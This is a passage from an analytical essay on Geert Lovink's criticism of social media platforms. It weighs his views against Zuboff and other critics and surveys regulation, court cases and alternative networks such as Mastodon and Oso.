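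Lovink and Zuboff disagree about the role of violence, though he does not present it as a disagreement. Zuboff distinguishes the power of surveillance capitalists from totalitarian rule because they can steer people without terror. Lovink now stresses violence. He told de Angelis about a "sliding scale" that starts with creating someone's profile and sorting them by nationality, race or fingerprints, and can end in expulsion or even extermination. Long before that, a person may be refused a visa or a home loan and never find out why. He traces his suspicion of registers to his mother, who as a teenager smuggled resistance newspapers by bicycle in Nazi-occupied Breda. On this view, a central database is dangerous even if no advertiser ever uses it, because a later government might. Zuboff's theory better explains why companies collected so much data.

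### What other critics object to

Other critics have made fuller cases against Zuboff, some of them on nettime, the mailing list that Lovink co-founded. The technology writer Evgeny Morozov published a long review in *The Baffler* in early 2019. In a passage quoted in a nettime thread, he argues that resistance will not succeed until people understand surveillance capitalism as capitalism, meaning a set of relations between labour, capital and the state rather than a group of firms that went wrong. In the same thread, Cramer (2019) pointed out that Zuboff had popularised the term but that others had analysed the problem before her, including Christian Fuchs in a 2011 paper on Facebook and privacy.

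Stalder's (2019) objection is the one on nettime closest to Lovink's own concerns. He complains that Zuboff mentions free software only in connection with Google's Android, and Wikipedia only once, as a source. She therefore never asks why such alternatives exist or how to support them, which leaves Apple as the only alternative. Lovink has spent his career on this question, so it is odd that he does not put it to her in his own introduction. Stalder's criticism of the book is fair, but it does not challenge her explanation of how Google makes money.

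The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow accepts that surveillance is harmful but thinks tech companies get their power from monopoly. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, he treats their claims of mind control largely as sales talk, and he wants governments to break them up and make their services work with competitors'. Hill, in *The Curse of Concentration*, recommends the book as a complement to Zuboff's. If Doctorow is right, users stay on Facebook because their friends are there, not because they are subtly manipulated. Lovink says much the same about what people lose socially by leaving, so it is harder to understand why he relies on the idea of behavioural modification.

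In *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas comes closest to Lovink's view of the techlash. He notes that Europe and California passed privacy laws and that organisations everywhere had to adjust their newsletter sign-ups, "but the data overlords marched on".

### Zuboff and *The Social Dilemma*

Lovink usually complains that critics leave each user to cope alone. This does not apply to Zuboff, who says individuals cannot solve the problem and asks legislatures to do it. Her argument is still individual in that she defends each person's freedom to decide their own future and have somewhere to withdraw to. Stalder calls her right to sanctuary an elaborate version of "my home is my castle". But people often need collective action to secure an individual right, as when trade unions won the weekend.

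A 2018 teachers' strike in West Virginia shows how this can work. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes how the teachers' health insurance plan introduced Go365, an app that tracked their wellness activities. Anyone who failed to earn 3,000 points by the end of the year would pay an extra $25 a month and face higher deductibles. Teachers found this invasive, and their anger helped to start the strike. The authorities made the programme voluntary before the strike began and later dropped it, so the teachers kept their data without going on a digital detox or building a new app.

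*The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix released in September 2020, helps explain why people group Zuboff with humane tech. According to Loeb's review for boundary 2 online, the film shows Tristan Harris rehearsing a talk in which he says that there is a problem in the tech industry and "it doesn't have a name". After Harris describes his awakening at Google, the film names the problem surveillance capitalism and Zuboff comes on screen to explain it, so her theory is presented as the answer to a question that Harris had asked about design.

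Harris explains why an app tries to hold people's attention, and Zuboff explains what the company does with the data it gathers from them. Their accounts are compatible up to a point, but they disagree about the remedy. Some of the former insiders in the film insist that nobody intended the harm and that there is no single bad guy, which suggests that better-informed designers could fix the problem. Zuboff thinks the business works as its owners want it to. In the film, she compares trade in predictions of human behaviour to the trades in organs and slaves, and says that governments should outlaw it. The closing credits include advice to turn off notifications and keep devices out of the bedroom. Lovink's complaint is a fair criticism of that ending, but the film also includes Zuboff's demand for abolition.

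### Fines, verdicts and age limits

Lovink wrote "nothing changes" in 2018, within months of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and repeated the idea in 2021. Courts and parliaments take longer than that to act, and by late 2026 they had produced several results that count against his claim.

In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which makes them reduce risks to users. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the first law for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for targeted advertising. In December the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would also let Europeans choose advertising that uses less of their data. This option directly affects what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus. The fine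 was less than 0.2% of Meta's annual revenue, though the law allows up to 10%. The new option matters more than the fine if Meta presents it fairly.

The second law has begun to affect design. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless feed, autoplay and notifications broke the law, and that the company needed to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected this view, but the Commission was now calling for the sort of change that Lovink thinks only collective pressure can bring. The Commission has also moved to weaken regulation. In November 2025 it proposed loosening parts of the EU's main privacy law, partly to help companies develop AI.

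In the United States, a 20-year-old woman sued over the effect of social media on her mental health as a child. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless scrolling, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. Meta's share was $4.2 million, roughly 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. But thousands of similar claims were waiting, and the trial was meant to show what they might be worth. The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The companies contested both verdicts. Internal company documents were important evidence, which is a reason to value leaks even if people keep using the platforms.

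So Lovink was wrong that evidence has no consequences. He is more convincing in *Stuck on the Platform*, where he applies a stricter test and writes that "a radical makeover of the core infrastructure" never came. None of these decisions gives users a share in running a platform or makes it easy for a group of friends to move elsewhere together. Zuboff could not claim a full victory either, because selling predictions of people's behaviour remains legal.

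Australia has gone furthest in taking people off the platforms. Since 10 December 2025, services including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not punish children or their parents. In January 2026, the country's online safety regulator said companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure does not show how many children stopped using social media, since many have several accounts and some quickly found ways around the checks.

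Lovink told de Angelis that the exodus from social media "will have to happen together". The age limit is meant to make this happen for under-16s, so that a 14-year-old who leaves Instagram does not leave all their friends behind. But it leaves the product unchanged for everyone else, and platforms must find out who is under 16. They may not insist on government identity documents, so some estimate age from a scan of the user's face. In the same interview, Lovink said the underlying problem was the linking of people's posts to their identities.

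## What does he propose instead, and has it worked?

Lovink proposes what he calls data prevention, which means not recording the link between a post and a person. He also wants citizens to take over the infrastructure beneath the platforms, and users to leave together for something better. The tools he recommends have improved since he called for alternatives in 2011, but most people have not switched to them.

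### Data prevention

Privacy campaigners usually ask companies to protect the data they hold. According to the abstract of *Data prevention manifesto* (2016), that approach has lost momentum because people know they are being tracked and pretend they aren't. The alternative, in an essay from the Institute of Network Cultures (2022), is to collect nothing and "uninstall the databases" that already exist.

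Lovink's interest in this goes back to a Dutch census of the early 1970s. In *Sad by Design* he remembers following the protests against it when he was ten, because his mother had joined them. Accurate population records had helped the Nazis find and deport most Dutch Jews, so the protesters wanted to prevent the count, whatever the government meant to do with it.

The census protesters largely won. After trials suggested that many people would refuse to answer the next census, the government cancelled it, and the Netherlands has not held a traditional one since 1971. But Statistics Netherlands now produces similar figures from population registers and other official records, without asking anyone.

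Data prevention works better when the people who build a service want it. Signal, a messaging app that Lovink recommends, stores very little. When American prosecutors demanded a user's records, it could hand over only the dates the person had joined and last connected. A company that sells targeted advertising has no reason to copy this. EU law already requires firms to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, but a firm whose purpose is targeting needs a lot. Lovink would abolish targeting itself, which would presumably require a law, and he has little faith in laws.

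### Stacktivism, from the app to the cable

Engineers use "stack" for the layers of equipment and software that a service depends on. The design theorist Benjamin Bratton distinguishes six: earth, cloud, city, address, interface and user. Stacktivism is activism that takes on all six layers together. P2P Foundation's *Stacktivism* cites a use of the word from 2013, before Lovink's 2020 essay on it.

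In *Sad by Design*, Lovink borrows a distinction from hacktivists between private, state and public stacks, and his goal is the public one. Companies run the private stack for consumers, and governments run the state stack for subjects, both on closed technology. Citizens would own and operate the public stack, using open technology and the principles of the commons (resources that people share and govern together).

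In the abstract of his essay, Lovink names the people who might build his alternative, including community wifi groups, interface designers, computer scientists and governance experts, who now work separately. They would also have to take an interest in technical standards. Lovink thinks the public finds these boring and leaves them to engineers and corporate lawyers, although whoever writes them decides how freely people can communicate. He tells stacktivists not to wait for governments to act, and to demand "the entire bloody bakery" instead of a piece of the cake.

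Leaving even one platform involves every layer. In January 2025 more than 60 German-speaking universities and research institutes jointly announced that they would stop using X. Suppose a Dutch university follows them and moves to Oso.social, a network that the Amsterdam research organisation Waag Futurelab is developing. Netkwesties' *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech* describes how Oso works.

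At the user layer, Oso promises the university control of its data and digital identity, but the university's followers on X have to join a new platform. The interface is an open-source application, although most people will open it on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software. Oso's addresses use the AT Protocol, a shared standard that lets people on different services follow one another. In principle, users can move their accounts to another provider and keep their posts and followers. Nobody owns the protocol, but the American company Bluesky developed it and set up the directory that lists most accounts.

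The city layer covers buildings and local networks. A Dutch university is already close to Lovink's ideal here, because it gets its internet connection from SURF, a cooperative of education and research institutions. In the cloud layer, Oso starts out on servers from Hetzner, a private German company, and promises to keep the data in Europe. The earth layer consists of electricity, minerals and chips, and neither Waag nor the university has much say over them. Oso also needs moderators, and will rely on Bluesky's labelling service until it has its own.

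The university could therefore stop posting on X in an afternoon, but it would still depend on several private companies. The move would help, because Waag could replace Hetzner without the university losing its readers. However, a non-profit service can fail when its commercial host does. Signal, which belongs to a non-profit foundation, rents much of its computing from large American cloud companies, and it went down when Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025.

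### Why not a public Facebook?

In *Platform Capitalism*, the political theorist Nick Srnicek asks states to invest in public platforms that the people would own and control, independently of the surveillance apparatus. He also suggests using the platforms' data to distribute resources. Lovink replies in *Sad by Design* that Srnicek never questions the platform logic. A publicly owned Facebook would still be the kind of central database Lovink fears. He prefers a federation, in which many small services run separately and exchange messages through a common protocol, so that nobody can seize control from the centre.

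Srnicek's single, well-funded public service would be easier to use than hundreds of small ones, and it could pay moderators and engineers, while small servers often depend on volunteers. Lovink is drawn to the idea too. He writes in the same chapter that a platform could bring social energies together, but then asks who anyone would trust with that much responsibility.

### The commons and organised networks

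Lovink wants people to be able to take shared infrastructure for granted. "Good infrastructure is self-evidently enjoyed, not noticed," he writes in the last chapter of *Sad by Design*. He describes a "minimal commons" that rests on habit and informal agreement rather than contracts. He finds Creative Commons, the set of licences that lets people share their work, too reformist because it is still a matter for lawyers.

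Research on older commons suggests that they need more rules than this. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that the ones that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties. Users can safely ignore a commons, including shared software, only if somebody else is paying attention to it. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. Whoever planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's overstretched volunteer maintainer.

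Organised networks, which Lovink has developed with the Sydney media theorist Ned Rossiter since 2005, might supply those people. They are small groups with strong ties, whose members know and rely on one another, whereas the ties on Facebook are mostly weak ones between acquaintances. In a passage from *Stuck on the Platform* that Kolpinets quotes, Lovink wants such groups to use temporary tools for a particular job, and to replace the profile with the project and the "like" with collective decisions. A dozen tenants who meet every week can organise a rent strike more easily than 10,000 people who have liked a page about housing.

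The tenants still need to reach the other 10,000, and Lovink has no method for that. He admitted in *Sad by Design*, 14 years after he and Rossiter began, that "we have yet to design how strong ties operate". He also told de Angelis that the guerrilla style of tactical media "makes it hard for resistance to scale up".

### Leaving together

*Stuck on the Platform* adds larger-scale demands. The publisher's summary, reproduced by the Barcelona communication institute InCom-UAB, lists an exodus movement, campaigns to break up monopoly platforms, the rebuilding of the internet as public infrastructure, and the removal of certain corporations from the bodies that govern the internet.

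"Rebuilding" refers to a decision that Lovink thinks went wrong three decades ago. In *Interview with Geert Lovink by Petar Jandrić*, Jandrić asked him about the internet's effect on democracy, and Lovink began with the early 1990s, when the internet lost its chance to become public infrastructure. The American government paid for the internet's main backbone until 1995, then left the job to commercial networks.

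These demands fit badly with his view of the state. Only a government or court can break up Meta, yet he told Sudewo that he does not believe in regulation or reform. He wants platforms "socialized into public infrastructure", like libraries or cooperatives, with no role for the state, though most public libraries depend on taxes. He has better grounds for doubting that a break-up will happen soon, because in November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's case for separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta.

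The remaining proposal, the exodus, does not depend on courts. Lovink compares it to desertion, and he told de Angelis that it will happen only "during a period of shock". He mentioned wars, environmental catastrophes and another pandemic to Sudewo. The last pandemic had the opposite effect. In the acknowledgements of *In der Plattformfalle*, Lovink writes that it brought technology giants unprecedented growth in revenue and power, while movements critical of technology failed to gain political force. People in lockdown needed the platforms more, so a shock helps only if it damages the platforms and leaves people free to go elsewhere.

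### The record since 2011

Lovink demands that other critics bring about change, but his own side did poorly by that standard for years. In *Sad by Design* he concedes that the alternatives introduced in 2011 "haven't made much progress at all".

Mastodon followed in 2016 and is the best-known attempt at a federated social network. Anyone can run a server, and people on different servers can follow one another, much as people with different email providers can exchange messages. People who change servers can take their followers, but not their old posts. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Mastodon grew within weeks from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million. This was the kind of shock Lovink has in mind, but most newcomers did not stay. By 2025 Mastodon had fewer than a million monthly users, while Meta's rival service Threads had more than 400 million.

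Mastodon has done better at sharing power. Its founder, Eugen Rochko, had run it from the start and held its trademark. In November 2025 he stepped down as chief executive and began transferring his Mastodon assets to a non-profit funded largely by donations. The transfer is a protection against control by one owner that users of X don't have.

Public institutions have found it harder to keep such services going than to start them. In 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor opened a Mastodon server for European institutions. It closed the server two years later because no other institution would take it over. The European Commission now runs its own server.

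Dutch efforts have also struggled. Netkwesties reports that the computer scientist Bart Jacobs spent five years developing PubHubs, a network with strong privacy protection, and that hardly anyone has shown interest. Hyves, a Dutch social network that returned in 2026, grew quickly at first, but its growth then slowed. The people behind Oso hope to open it in early 2027. The newspaper *Trouw* is joining a test with about 150 readers to see how it might use the network for its journalism. Waag's director, Marleen Stikker, was a pioneer of Digital City, as was Lovink, so the people behind Oso have plenty of experience. Waag also received €4.4 million in public subsidies in 2025, for all its work and not just for Oso.

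The European plans are much larger and give states a bigger role. Lovink praised EuroStack to de Angelis because it shows how the layers depend on one another, from apps to data centres. Francesca Bria, its best-known advocate, led a 2025 report that put EuroStack's cost at €300 billion over ten years. Only governments and big companies could afford that. In December 2025 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands launched a joint body to support digital commons, with member states in charge. The body may well build parts of a public stack, but it does not match Lovink's vision of infrastructure without the state.

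### Kolpinets and the passive user

Ekaterina Kolpinets, an independent researcher in Moscow, thinks Lovink misjudges the people he wants to free. In her 2025 review article she argues that *Stuck on the Platform* treats users as one helpless mass, whatever their age, class or country, and leaves rescuing them to artists and geeks. She finds this elitist in a writer with anarchist sympathies. She also accuses him of borrowing his main concepts without developing them and of ignoring ethnographic research that did not suit his story.

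In some of that research, Taina Bucher interviewed 25 Facebook users about how they imagined the site's algorithm and how they tried to make it serve their purposes. Sophie Bishop found that YouTube creators shared "algorithmic gossip" about what made videos visible. Tiziano Bonini and Emiliano Treré studied delivery couriers in several countries, including Italy, India and Mexico. Members of a private WhatsApp group in Naples had set up a house where couriers could meet and rest, and associations in Jakarta had built roadside shelters.

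Kolpinets is right that these people are not passive. But a YouTuber who learns to make videos that the algorithm promotes has no more control over YouTube than before. The couriers are a better counterexample to Lovink's argument, although they still organise through an app that Meta owns. Lovink could also claim them as organised networks, since they have strong ties and a shared purpose.

Her other example is Telegram. She argues that Russians had already found the alternative Lovink was looking for, with small groups, niche channels and no algorithm ranking the posts. When Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, many people moved there. She cites a mobile operator's figures that Facebook lost 77% of its monthly users in Russia and Instagram lost 35%. By October 2023 Telegram reached 82.3 million people, 62% more than two years earlier.

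She raised this with Lovink when he joined the Moscow launch of his book by video. He replied that Telegram was a messenger like WhatsApp and that he belonged to a few groups run by artists from Eastern Europe. When she asked about its channels, he had no answer. This was a weak response from someone who had just published a Russian edition of a book about leaving platforms. By April 2025 he had a better reason for caution, telling Sudewo that he had doubts about Telegram because of its Russian ties and its base in Dubai. It is also centrally owned, so the Russians who moved there swapped one platform for another. Their move confirms his prediction that people will leave together under shock, but they may not go where he would like.

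Other readers accept the style that Kolpinets objects to. Dmitry Lebedev, who translated Lovink into Russian, writes in a passage she quotes that Lovink fires off intuitions and reminders in his criticism without trying to build a system. That is a fair defence of an essayist, but intuitions and reminders are less useful to a university that has to choose a server.

### Since 2022

Lovink called *Stuck on the Platform* a "book of despair" (*Buch der Verzweiflung*) in the German edition. His next major statement, the 2022 inaugural lecture *Extinction Internet* at the University of Amsterdam, was gloomier still. In it he described the end of an era of possibilities, by which point it was too late to adapt.

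By April 2025 he sounded more cheerful about software. He told Sudewo that "a lot of progress has been made" since 2011 and apologised for "the lost decade". Campaigners no longer had to promote one application at a time. They could offer a whole list, including Signal, the document editor CryptPad, and the network of services to which Mastodon belongs. But in the same interview he called the movement for public digital infrastructure "fragmented and tiny" and said the alternatives were not fundamentally different from what they replaced.

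*Platform Brutality*, published that September, proposes a harsher programme. *Out Now* (2025), the Institute of Network Cultures' announcement of the book, rejects regulation as the answer and calls for "the dismantling of the platform principle itself". It describes the book as both a eulogy and a final appeal to withdraw together or reinvent the internet, and lists the failure of existing alternatives among the book's subjects.

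Two months later Lovink told de Angelis he was confident that Generation Z could revolt. He admitted that when governments cut off social media, young protesters had mostly demanded their apps back. He wants Generation Z to experiment in "radical vibe labs", and cited as an inspiration the Facebook Museum, a temporary booth that the Dutch media arts organisation SETUP installed in Utrecht's central station. He thought making the phone itself uncool would be a task for the next generation.
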